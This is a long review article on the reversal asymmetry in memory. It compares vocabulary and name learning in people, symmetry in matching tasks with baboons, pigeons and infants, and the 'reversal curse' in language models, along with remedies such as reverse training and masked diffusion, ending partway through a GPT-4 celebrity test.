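Learners rarely know both words of a vocabulary pair equally well. An English speaker learning "chien, dog" has said "dog" thousands of times and may never have said "chien". The learner only has to recognize "chien" when translating from French, but has to produce it when translating into French.

Bourne, Healy and Schneider (2002) treat translation from English into French as the more difficult direction. In their experiments, people trained for three rounds on French and English word pairs and then took a test. A week later, they took another test and relearned the pairs. Those who had first trained in the harder direction showed greater savings when relearning, so the initial difficulty had some benefit.

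Griffin and Harley (1996), in *List learning of second language vocabulary*, ask which word in a translation pair learners should study first. Answering this requires an experiment that varies the direction of study separately from the direction of the test. The invented scores below show why.

| Direction of study | Tested French to English | Tested English to French |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | 80% (forward) | 40% (backward) |
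| English to French | 70% (backward) | 50% (forward) |

Averaged over both groups, people score 75% when producing English and 45% when producing French. This 30-point difference comes from the words themselves. Forward tests average 65% and backward tests 55%, so the order of study accounts for 10 points. An experimenter who taught only from French to English would find forward recall 40 points higher than backward recall and might attribute the whole difference to the order of study. Teaching only from English to French would give the opposite impression, with backward recall 20 points higher.

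Steinel, Hulstijn and Steinel used a design of this kind with idioms in *Second Language Idiom Learning in a Paired-Associate Paradigm* (2007). 129 Dutch university students learned twenty English idioms, either from English to Dutch or from Dutch to English, and were tested in both directions immediately afterwards and again three weeks later. The direction of learning affected their scores in both test directions, as it had in earlier experiments with single words. The difference between the two languages therefore does not fully explain the scores.

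However, the direction of learning affects both the order in which students see the words and which word they practice producing. A student who sees the Dutch phrase and tries to produce the English idiom practices producing English, the foreign language. *Re-examining the effects of word writing on vocabulary learning* gives two reasons why this should help on a test that also asks for the foreign word. Such practice draws attention to how the word is written, while practice in the other direction draws attention to its meaning, and people tend to do better when the test resembles the way they learned. Neither reason requires the two words to be stored in sequence with the foreign word second.

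Terai, Yamashita and Pasich (2021), in *Effects of Learning Direction in Retrieval Practice on EFL Vocabulary Learning*, had 28 Japanese speakers learn new English words in both directions and found that the effect of direction also depended on their English proficiency. A single figure for the vocabulary asymmetry would therefore mean little without a description of the learners.

### Names and descriptions

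Like a foreign word, a person's name may be unfamiliar, and it usually tells the learner little about the person. But names are hard to recall even when the word itself is familiar. In a 1987 experiment, McWeeny and colleagues taught people surnames and occupations to go with unfamiliar faces. People recalled the occupations more easily, even when the same word could be either, as with "baker" the occupation and "Baker" the surname.

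The word was the same, so its familiarity cannot explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that an occupation connects to things the learner already knows, such as bread, ovens and early mornings, while a surname connects to very little. These connections would give a person more ways to recall the occupation.

The experiment cued both answers with a face, so it did not compare recalling a name from a description with recalling a description from a name. It still gives a reason to expect "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" to be harder than "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?", even for someone who read the description first. To separate the difficulty of recalling names from the effect of order, an experiment would need the same design as for vocabulary, with the name first in some facts and the description first in others.

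## Training experiments on language models

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on facts about invented people, putting the name first in some and the description first in others. They had GPT-4 invent the names and descriptions and paired them at random, so the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. One fact with the name first was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". One with the description first was that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne.

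Thirty of the facts always appeared with the name first, thirty always with the description first, and thirty in both orders, in separate documents. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order it appeared in. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (2020) on all these sentences together. They then asked about the facts that had appeared in only one order, in both directions, using prompts worded differently from the training sentences. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters (weights), gave exactly the right answer.

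| Order in training | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% (forward) | 0.0% (backward) |
| Description first | 0.1% (backward) | 96.7% (forward) |

Forward accuracy averaged 73% over the two kinds of fact. When the model was given the item that came second in training and asked for the first, its accuracy was practically zero, whether the first item was a name or a description. Overall, the model produced the correct name 48% of the time and the correct description 25% of the time, partly because a short name is easier to match exactly than a long description.

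A model with zero accuracy could still have a weak backward connection, one that makes the right name more probable without making it the top answer. To test this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. None of the twelve differences was statistically significant, and in eleven runs the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. The runs shared the same thirty facts, so they are not independent evidence, but there is no sign in them of a weak connection that a larger experiment would have revealed.

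This comparison is the basis for the strict definition of the reversal curse, but it covered only the facts that gave the name first. For facts that gave the description first, the evidence is the exact-match score, and a model could fail that test while assigning the right description a higher probability than a wrong one.

Because Berglund and colleagues controlled all of GPT-3's training data about these people, they could identify the order of the training sentences as the cause of the failure. That control also means the experiment can't show how common the failure is among real facts, many of which appear in training data in both orders. They also asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents, which is closer to ordinary use, but they did not know what was in its training data.

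### Remedies that failed

Berglund and colleagues (2023) tried several ways to prevent the failure. They used the 30 wordings of each fact partly because earlier work had found that paraphrases help models use what they learn in fine-tuning. Larger models did no better than small ones, and changing the training settings did not help GPT-3 or Llama-7B. A larger training set of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts of each type and 100 wordings of each fact, did not help either. The smallest GPT-3 model trained on it scored 0.0% in both backward tests.

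In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models (2023) on instructions instead of facts. The instructions gave set answers to 1,100 questions, such as "Charlotte's Web" for a question about a favourite childhood book. Some models were trained on instructions that named the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and others on instructions that named the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). For 1,000 of the questions, the training data also included examples of the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, the models scored above 80% if the instruction had named the question first but below 7% if it had named the answer first, despite the 1,000 examples of how to carry out such instructions.

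The thirty facts that appeared in both orders were meant to encourage meta-learning, so that the models would reverse the other facts too. They did not, but thirty examples may be too few to teach a general rule.

Later experiments trained models on many more examples in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) paired artificial names made of code words and trained a model on every pair in the forward order and half of them in the backward order. With ordinary training, the model still scored 0% when tested backward on the other half. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) used an artificial world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, which gave 40,000 possible statements, counting both directions. Only 200 backward statements were withheld. A small autoregressive model trained from scratch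 on the other 39,800 scored close to zero on those 200.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model trained on next-token prediction will learn reversal by itself, given enough examples. The artificial worlds are much simpler than ordinary text, which should have made the rule easier to learn. A large model with varied pretraining might learn it where a small one doesn't, although Berglund and colleagues saw no sign of improvement up to 175 billion parameters.

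### Evidence from influence functions

Fine-tuning on short invented sentences differs from pretraining, where models acquire most of their knowledge. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a similar effect of order in pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how its output would change if a particular text were added to its training data.

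Grosse and colleagues first noticed the effect in real training texts. The texts that most influenced a model to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. They then measured how strongly invented sentences influenced the completion "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that gave the office first had a strong influence, even when reworded, while those that gave the name first had much less.

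The small remaining influence did not depend on the mention of the presidency, because it stayed the same when Grosse and colleagues deleted that mention from the reversed sentence and left only the name. In the psychologists' terms, the reversed sentence seems to have raised the response availability of "Zorald Pfaff" without connecting the name to the presidency.

Translation showed the same pattern. The texts that most helped a model translate from English into Mandarin were mainly English passages followed by their Mandarin translations. In one example, putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. So the effect extends beyond isolated facts to a skill that models perform well.

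Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a model's layers. The lower layers mostly encode the preceding words, while the upper layers predict the next one. Training on a sentence that begins with "George Washington" would therefore change how the lower layers encode the name, while training on a sentence that ends with it would change how the upper layers predict it. Since the layers do not share weights, learning in one set would not carry over to the other.

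This evidence is valuable because it comes from a different method and concerns pretraining, but it is indirect because influence functions estimate the effect of small changes to a model that has finished training. As Grosse and colleagues point out, models might learn to generalize across word orders through larger changes during training, which the method can't detect. The experiments with artificial worlds, which followed training from start to finish, make this less likely.

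### Choosing the answer from a list

All the backward tests so far required recall. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) added a recognition test in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' one-order facts. The models were two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5 (both 2023), plus Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024). They then asked each question in open form and as multiple choice with four options, where guessing would score 25%. The table shows the range of scores across the six models.

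| Order in training | Answer required | Open question | Four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (forward) | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name (backward) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name (forward) | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Description (backward) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

The open scores measure how many of the right words appear in the answer, so a few percent may only reflect common words.

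After training with the name first, the models almost never produced the name when given the description. But when choosing from four options, they picked the correct name about as often as the correct description. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models learned that the name and description belong together but are poor at backward recall.

This success does not require a backward connection, however, because the options supply the names. A model can go forward from each name to the description it learned and choose the name whose description matches.

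Models that learned facts with the description first could name the person described, such as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", when asked directly, but they did hardly better than guessing when they had to choose among four names. In Tulving's experiment, people also failed to recognize words they could recall, but only about 10% of those words.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. They asked the Llama 2 and Vicuna models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. In every set of questions, at least 70% of the facts they wrote down began with a name, even when the question gave a description. Llama 2 13B, for example, had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him.

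The bias is consistent with all the results in the table. If a model starts from names, it will be able to answer multiple-choice questions when it has learned to go from names to descriptions, whether the question asks for the name or the description, but not when it has learned only to go from descriptions to names. A simpler theory, that models choose whichever option appeared near the words of the question in training, can't explain this difference, because the name and the description appeared equally close together in both orders. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of training the bias away, with little success.

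Lin and colleagues' results narrow the original claim, because models that fail to produce a name may still be able to use what they learned about it when the prompt includes it. The results also show that a multiple-choice test is not always more lenient, since a tester who relied on one would have missed that the models had stored the fact about Hawthorne.

### Word order and the meaning of relations

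Many backward questions change the relation as well as the order. Someone who has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and is asked "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" has to go from the second name to the first. They also have to know that if she is his mother, he is her son. A model might fail because it hasn't learned how "mother" and "son" are related.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (January 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained small models of the 2019 GPT-2 design from scratch on texts about invented people. For some families, the texts stated each relationship in both directions, so the models could learn that if A is the father of B, then B is the son of A. For the families in the test, the texts stated each relationship in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B".

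| Question | Answer | Order | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of who? | B | Forward | As in training |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Forward | Inverse |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Backward | As in training |

With suitable training, the models correctly answered over 95% of the forward questions that used the inverse relation, such as who the son of A is. They did far worse on backward questions, even those that repeated the relation word from the training text, such as who the father of B is. If the difficulty lay in inverse relations, these results should have been reversed. Friendship produced the same gap between forward and backward questions, although there is no inverse to learn, because if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A.

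This is good evidence that order causes the failure. That explanation also fits Berglund and colleagues' experiments, where most of the backward questions involved no new relation. For example, someone who learns who composed "Abyssal Melodies" does not need an inverse for "composer" to answer "Who composed it?"

The backward failure was less complete here than in GPT-3. At best, the models answered about half the backward questions about family relations stated in the texts. One possible reason is that each training paragraph presented several facts, including people's jobs, in a shuffled order, so B's name sometimes came before A's. The models could have learned a connection from B to A that way, without any sentence giving the relationship backwards.

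A low score can also have causes unrelated to direction. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of training samples to 200,000, accuracy on the forward questions with inverse relations fell below 5%, but by then the models were good at applying the same rules to unfamiliar people introduced in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues think that the small models knew the rules but could not memorize so many names, and larger models did do better. An experimenter who ran only the first test could have mistaken a failure to memorize facts for a failure to learn the rules.

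The texts stated people's jobs in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"), and for jobs the gap between forward and backward questions nearly disappeared. The same models still generated their answers from left to right, which suggests that the order of the training text is a more exact cause of the gap than left-to-right generation, the cause Zhu and colleagues propose.

Most of the results come from single training runs on sentences built from templates. Zhu and colleagues also continued training a pretrained GPT-2 (2019), but did not measure the gap between forward and backward questions in that model.

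### Training in both directions

If reversal failures come from the order of the text, training on the opposite order should help. Golovneva and colleagues did this automatically by training models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. The model still predicts the next token, but a description that followed a name in the original comes before it in the reversed copy.

The results depend on how the text is reversed. Reversing a sentence word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model gets no practice producing the name in its usual form. In the test with code words, this method worked for 96% of two-word names but only 2% of five-word names. Keeping each name intact worked for all of them. For ordinary text, Golovneva and colleagues also tried cutting sentences at random into segments of up to 25 tokens and reversing the order of the segments.

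With this method, Llama 2 7B (2023) went from 0% to 99% on backward questions about invented celebrities whose names came first in training. When the description came first, backward accuracy rose from 4% to 70%. Reversing everything except the names raised accuracy on these description-first facts only from 4% to 6%, presumably because the words of the descriptions were still in the wrong order.

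Training on reversed text can teach a model to recall facts in the missing direction, but sometimes only narrowly. Golovneva and colleagues also used 100,000 invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li, who had independently found the reversal failure in 2023 in models trained from scratch. Each biography began with the person's full name and then gave six details. After training on reversed text, a model could almost always give the full name from all six details, but almost never from the date of birth alone. In the reversed biographies the name came after all the details, so the model had learned to produce it from the whole set.

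Reverse training takes extra computing time because the model has to process every text twice. On standard tests, a model with 1.4 billion parameters pretrained with reversed segments averaged 48.8%. A model trained for the same computing time on twice as much ordinary text averaged 49.4%, and one trained on the same text as the first model, but only once and in the normal order, averaged 47.5%. Both reverse training and the remedy proposed in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) keep the model autoregressive.

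Another approach is to hide words and train the model to restore them. BERT (2018) learned language this way, using the text on both sides of each gap. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on facts about invented celebrities. Half of the facts appeared in both orders, and the model correctly answered 86.4% of the backward questions about the other half. They also adapted the method to Gemma 3 4B (2025), an autoregressive model. Each training example contained a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence. When the name was blanked out, the description in the first copy came before the name Gemma had to predict in the second. Gemma correctly answered 45.0% of the backward questions, compared with almost none after ordinary training.

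Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without hiding the name. The models could still use the text on both sides of each gap, but they never had to work out the name from the description. Backward accuracy fell to 0% for both BERT and Gemma. Even with access to text on both sides, the models therefore needed practice at predicting the item that the backward question asks for, much as people recall a word better after practice at producing it.

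Even that practice is not always enough. In the artificial world of 1,000 entities, a masked model trained from scratch succeeded reliably only when training hid both the first and the second item of a statement. Golovneva and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models like BERT still showed the reversal curse. What the training hides and how many other facts appear in both orders may explain why the results differ.

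Masked diffusion models extend this kind of training to the generation of whole texts. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B (both 2025), on facts in one order only. The two models correctly answered between 35% and 82% of the backward questions about parents and children and about a set of general facts. Qwen-3.5 4B (2026), an autoregressive model designed for reasoning, correctly answered at most 3%.

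This comparison is less controlled than those with invented people. The facts about parents and children come from Berglund and colleagues' work on real celebrities, so some may have been in the models' pretraining data. That might be why Llama 3.1 8B (2024), which is also autoregressive, answered up to 16% of the backward questions correctly in one of the tests. But prior knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the diffusion models' advantage, which was large on every set of facts.

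Jeon and colleagues point out that masked training only partly supplies the missing direction. When training hides the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model has to predict the name from a description that comes after the gap, whereas in a backward question the description comes before it. The model has practised predicting the name from the description, but with the words in a different order, so it still has to transfer what it learned from one order to the other.

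Jeon and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment. They trained single-layer models on pairs of letters in which the lowercase letter always came before its capital, then gave the models the capital first and asked for the lowercase letter. The masked models answered 34% to 56% of these questions correctly, depending on the length of the sequence, while autoregressive models answered none. Their analysis of how training changes the weights suggests that a masked model stores the connection from the capital to the lowercase letter without tying it to a position. Consistent with this, backward accuracy depended heavily on how the model encoded position. On the shortest sequences, it was 43% with the method that LLaDA and Dream use, but almost 100% with another that keeps position more separate from content.

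In Jeon and colleagues' tests, diffusion models still answered forward questions more accurately than backward ones. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) likewise report in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that access to the text on both sides does not eliminate reversal failures. Dream did well less consistently than LLaDA, perhaps because its developers built it from an autoregressive model and some of the left-to-right bias survived the conversion.

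## People, animals and models taught in one direction only

The models in the training experiments learned each fact in one order and never practised the other. Most word-pair experiments made the task easier for people. Kahana's students, for example, saw both words of a pair together and knew that either could be the cue. For a fair comparison, people have to learn in one direction and be tested in the other. They also need to have no chance to practise the reverse in between, because such practice helps models too, as Zhu and colleagues found.

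The closest experiments use matching tasks, which don't require words and so also work with animals. The participant sees one picture, the sample, and picks its partner from two or more others. Once participants have learned to pick B when they see A, the experimenter shows them B and offers A among the choices. Researchers call success on this reversed task "symmetry", a term that describes only what the participant does, not how memory stores the pair.

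Psychologists long assumed that people pass this test, but Chartier and Fagot surveyed 37 human studies in *Associative symmetry* (2022) and concluded that only three truly demonstrated symmetry. Only one of those, with five participants, suggested that people form it spontaneously. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, describe the two main flaws the survey found. Most studies showed the sample and its partner on the screen together at least briefly, which may have taught both directions. Many also used instructions that described the pairs as working both ways.

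### A task in which reversing gives the wrong answer

Navarro and Wasserman avoided these problems with a task that penalizes people for reversing what they have learned. The pictures were twelve hard-to-name objects and twelve complex colour patterns, divided into two networks. In a one-way network, no correct pairing is also correct in reverse. For example, if object 1 goes with pattern 1, then pattern 1 goes with object 2. Every picture appears equally often as a sample and as a choice, so unequal response availability can't explain the results.

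Suppose the sample is pattern 1, so the correct choice is object 2. On some trials the wrong choice is an unrelated object. On others, which Navarro and Wasserman call conflict trials, the wrong choice is object 1. Someone who has learned only forward connections should find both kinds of trial equally hard. Someone who has also connected pattern 1 back to object 1 will be tempted to choose object 1 on conflict trials. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of trial therefore measures symmetry.

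Three groups of twenty people, recruited online, each completed 480 trials and learned after every choice whether it was correct. One group learned a one-way network and a two-way network, in which if B was the correct answer to A, A was also the correct answer to B. The other two groups learned only one-way networks. For the last group, the sample disappeared one second before the choices appeared. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

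| What the group learned | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A one-way and a two-way network, pictures together | 81% | 55% |
| Two one-way networks, pictures together | 71% | 54% |
| Two one-way networks, one-second gap | 75% | 58% |

The figures for the first group are for its one-way network. In the groups that learned only one-way networks, 37 of 40 people did worse on conflict trials, and the median difference was 15 percentage points with or without the gap. The median difference was 27 points in the first group, which also learned a two-way network. Navarro and Wasserman removed the two-way network for the other groups because it may have encouraged people to treat all the pictures as fixed pairs.

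This is good evidence that people form more than a forward connection, even when nobody teaches them the reverse. The tendency persisted even though above-average accuracy earned a bonus. But the task required recognition, not recall. Someone who saw object 1 among the choices could have remembered that it goes with pattern 1, noticed that pattern 1 was the sample, and chosen object 1 by mistake. This mistake requires only a forward connection, just as a chat model can find the right name in a multiple-choice question by starting from the names. So the experiment shows that people confuse the two directions, but not that pattern 1 alone would have brought object 1 to mind.

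People's symmetry may also depend on details of the task. The preprint *Questioning robustness of a human proto-symbolic capacity* reports three experiments with 165 adults. The adults showed symmetry under the standard procedure, but minor changes to the procedure greatly weakened the evidence for symmetry. The preprint attributes much of the usual result to people's assumptions about the task.

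### Monkeys, pigeons and infants

Animals find reversal much harder than people do. In 1982 Sidman and colleagues gave matching tasks to rhesus monkeys, baboons and children, and found no symmetry in the monkeys or baboons. Navarro and Wasserman gave an earlier version of their network task to twelve people and four pigeons. The people were less accurate on conflict trials, but the pigeons were not.

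*Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) cites two reviews that covered forty animal studies of symmetry, the ability to reverse a learned pairing without being trained to. The reviewer accepted only seven as clearly positive, five with pigeons and two with sea lions. All seven included extra training that got the animals used to seeing the pictures in different positions in the sequence. For instance, in a 2005 experiment by Frank and Wasserman, pigeons were more likely to show symmetry if they had also learned to match each picture to itself.

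Urcuioli proposed in 2008 that a pigeon may treat a picture it sees first as a different thing from the same picture seen second. The pigeon would then fail the reversed test because the picture now shown first is new to it. If Urcuioli is right, training the pigeon to match each picture to itself teaches it that the first and second versions are the same. Grosse and colleagues' similar explanation for models is that a model may process a name in different layers depending on whether it comes at the start or the end of a sentence.

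The comparison with people was also uneven. Chartier and Rey (2020), in *Is symmetry inference an essential component of language?*, point out that classic human studies, including Sidman's, also trained participants to match items to themselves. They suggest that people might need this training to show symmetry. Navarro and Wasserman's later results make that unlikely, since their participants showed symmetry without it.

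Chartier and Fagot then tested twenty baboons without any extra training. Each animal learned two pairs of shapes, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, in one direction until it was at least 80% correct on both. The sample and choices then swapped roles. In one condition the original partners stayed together, and in the other they were crossed, so that B1 went with A2. Every baboon did both conditions with different shapes. If the baboons had formed only forward connections, the two conditions should have been equally difficult.

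In the first forty trials, the baboons scored 54.1% when the partners stayed together and 45.6% when they were crossed. They then needed an average of 42 blocks of forty trials to learn the reversed pairs, but 77 to learn the crossed ones. The effect came mainly from the pair each baboon had learned better, for which accuracy was 66% when the partners stayed together and 32.5% when they were crossed. On the first reversed trial, before any feedback about the new task, 17 of the 20 baboons chose correctly.

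Baboons can therefore form some backward connection from one-way training, although 66% is well below the 80% they had reached in the forward direction. If their knowledge had transferred completely, they should have relearned a full set of pairs within the first block, but none did. The small average effect helps to explain why earlier studies, many with only a few monkeys, found nothing. Chartier and Fagot suggest that people and baboons store both the order of a pair and the fact that its members go together. This fits Navarro and Wasserman's results, in which people in a one-way network learned which picture came next but were still drawn to the one that belonged with it.

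Some researchers have argued that spontaneous reversal is special to humans and makes language possible. Using the word "dog" requires connecting the word to the animal and the animal to the word. In 2019, Kabdebon and Dehaene-Lambertz reported spontaneous reversal in infants who can't yet speak, which would support this view. They played five-month-olds patterns of nonsense syllables, each followed by a label such as a picture of a lion. They then reversed the order for 34 infants, whose brain activity differed depending on whether the label matched the pattern.

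Chartier and Rey object that the infants had already experienced the pairs in reverse during training. The same pattern and label alternated twelve times in a row, and the pause between pairs (733 milliseconds) was shorter than the interval within a pair (980 milliseconds). An infant who heard the pattern, saw the label and heard the pattern again had experienced both orders. By their count, the infants had experienced matching reversed pairs about fourteen times before the test and mismatched ones about three times.

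That leaves the question about infants open. Chartier and Rey suspect that language could cause symmetry in older children and adults. People silently name what they see and repeat the names to themselves, which would turn a one-way sequence into a two-way one, as the infants' alternating training does. Pictures that are hard to name, like Navarro and Wasserman's, make this more difficult but don't prevent it.

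### The same facts for people and models

Unlike these experiments, *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) gave people and language models the same material, based on an invented ranking of how well Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy played chess. The learners never saw the ranking itself. They judged whether statements about neighbours in it, such as "Kennedy is better at chess than Einstein", were true or false, and then learned the correct answer. Each of the four neighbouring pairs had one statement with "better" and one with "worse", both with the same name first.

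The test had forty statements. Eight came from training, and eight put the same neighbours in the opposite order ("Einstein is worse at chess than Kennedy"). The other twenty-four compared people further apart in the ranking. Judging those required combining several learned facts, at least one in reverse.

Seventy-two people went through the training statements twenty times, with arithmetic questions in between to interrupt them. Han and McClelland also fine-tuned three 2024 models, DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, on the same statements for 75 rounds. Half the rankings put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and the other half put him below.

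In the test, people averaged 90% with the expected ranking and 86% with the unexpected one. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%. These averages understate the difference in reversal because they include the statements from training, which the models judged almost perfectly. The models did no better than guessing on the reversed statements, while people were accurate on every kind of statement.

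The human averages cover only the 54 people who scored at least 80% in the last four rounds of training. Leaving out the other 18 raised the averages considerably. If they had been included and had guessed every answer in the test, the human averages would have been about 83% and 75%, only slightly above the models'. But people can't reverse a fact they haven't learned. Even with the exclusions, the most important contrast remains that all the models learned the training statements perfectly and still could not reverse them. The conclusion about people, however, applies only to those who learned well, and they may have done so partly because they could reorganize the facts.

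The models are a more serious limitation, because much more capable ones have appeared since 2024. Han and McClelland also used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They chose its settings after trying only eight combinations, so other settings might have given better results. But the method is unlikely to be the only cause of the reversal failures, because models trained from scratch without it also fail to reverse facts. There seems to be no published replication with newer models, other training methods or another group of people.

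The true-or-false format also makes this a test of recognition. Both names were always on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who learned the statement about Kennedy and Einstein could have produced Kennedy's name when asked who is better than Einstein. The experimenters taught only one direction, but people could have practised the reverse in their heads.

### What people did while learning

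After the test, Han and McClelland asked the 54 people whether they had kept the whole ranking in mind. Twenty-nine said they had done so to a high degree while learning, and 37 said so about the test. These "rankers" were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others and nearly perfect on every kind of statement. They also judged reversed statements about as quickly as the ones they had learned.

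People who relied less on a ranking could still reverse what they had learned, but they took longer over reversed statements than over familiar ones. This resembles backward recall of short lists, where people seem to rebuild the answer from what they know in the forward direction. People who ranked the five names had already done that work during training, so they could read both "Kennedy is better than Einstein" and "Einstein is worse than Kennedy" off the same list.

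The self-reports can't show that forming a ranking caused the better scores, because people who remembered the statements well would also have found it easier to put the names in order. Han and McClelland therefore put the ranking in the prompt of Llama 3.1 70B, which then judged the test statements almost perfectly. When they instead supplied only the training statements needed for each question, it still did about as well as people. When the prompt contained all the training statements in their original form, the models did better than after fine-tuning but worse than people, and they had more trouble when Presley ranked above Einstein.

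Han and McClelland conclude that people succeed because they retrieve earlier statements while learning, reorganize them into a more useful form and answer from that form. Fine-tuning has no step that retrieves an earlier statement to compare with the current one.

Silent rehearsal would give people an advantage for a related reason. Someone who reads that Kennedy is better than Einstein may think "so Einstein is worse than Kennedy", and so practise producing Kennedy's name after Einstein's. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models need this kind of practice, in which they have to predict the item that originally came first. People can create it for themselves, but a model gets it only if someone adds it to the training.

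### Episodic memory as a remedy

Episodic memory is memory for particular experiences, such as reading a certain sentence this morning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that models lack something like it, and that this explains the reversal curse and several other failures. McClelland co-wrote both this paper and the one on the chess ranking, so the two proposals are not independent.

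Latent learning means picking up information that has no use now but may be useful later. The term comes from experiments on rats in mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but when they returned hungry or thirsty, they ran to the right places. Lampinen and colleagues argue that ordinary training mostly teaches a model what the current task requires. A model that trains on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to say whom Plato taught. The sentence also answers "Who taught Aristotle?", but the training task didn't require the model to learn that.

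The model can still find that answer when the sentence is in its context, as some of the same researchers had already shown in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). If a model could retrieve the original sentence when needed, it could read the answer from its context, which is easier than recalling it from its weights.

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial world like the one Coda-Forno and colleagues used, but withheld some backward statements from training. The ordinary model failed on those statements, although it had learned the forward versions and could reverse a statement given in its context. A second model received a relevant training document in its context, mixed with irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. It got most of the withheld statements right. Neither adding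 only irrelevant documents nor training the ordinary model on more text at a time helped much.

Another experiment used thousands of codebooks, each a list translating forty symbols into others. For some codebooks, the models saw certain entries in the list but never in a coded message. The ordinary model could recite these codebooks, and it could encode a message when the codebook was in its context, but it could not encode a message from memory if the message used those entries. Retrieval solved this problem too. So the failure extends beyond word order, and a model can store a fact well enough to recite it and still be unable to use it for a new purpose.

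Retrieval works only if the model has learned how to use a retrieved document. In the main experiment, one in eight training sequences contained a statement together with its reverse. Without these examples, the model with retrieval answered only about 12% of the withheld backward questions. Adults have had years of practice at restating things the other way round, which may be as important to their success as episodic memory.

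The benefit was smaller in more complicated tasks. When an artificial agent had to find its way to objects it had often passed but never had to reach, retrieval helped, but the agent still did far worse than on familiar goals. In a set of texts about categories and their properties, even the ordinary model did fairly well on reversals when similar things shared many properties, because it could guess from the resemblance. Its scores fell when Lampinen and colleagues removed those clues, so a model that answers some backward questions about real facts has not necessarily learned to reverse them.

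Learning from context is not always more flexible than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* tested whether models could distinguish strings that follow the rules of an artificial language from strings that don't. The two methods did equally well on strings unlike the examples the models had learned from. Context may only have an advantage in tasks like reversal, where the model has to use a specific fact in a new way rather than learn a general pattern.

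Studies of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for episodic memory, give the proposal some support as an explanation of human recall. Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments on rats and people but not in others, so Lampinen and colleagues claim only that episodic memory contributes to some forms of latent learning. Deliberate retrieval also doesn't explain Navarro and Wasserman's results very well. Their participants reversed pairs when this made them choose wrongly, which looks more like an association that forms automatically than a strategy for reaching the right answer.

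The largest gap in the proposal is how the right memory is found. In the experiments, the researchers chose the relevant document and gave it to the model, which they call oracle retrieval. A person asked who taught Aristotle has only the name "Aristotle" to search with. To recall the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", they must be able to reach it from its last word. Episodic memory can therefore explain human reversal only if people can retrieve an episode from either end, which is close to what Kahana found for word pairs.

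## Deployed models asked about real facts

Most questions to a chatbot concern real facts, which may appear in the model's training data in either order or both. Testing deployed models on such facts shows how much reversal failures affect the systems people use. These tests are harder to interpret than experiments with invented facts, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

### The celebrity test

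In 2023, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their mothers and fathers. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. They asked each question ten times and counted at least one correct answer as a success, but GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs.

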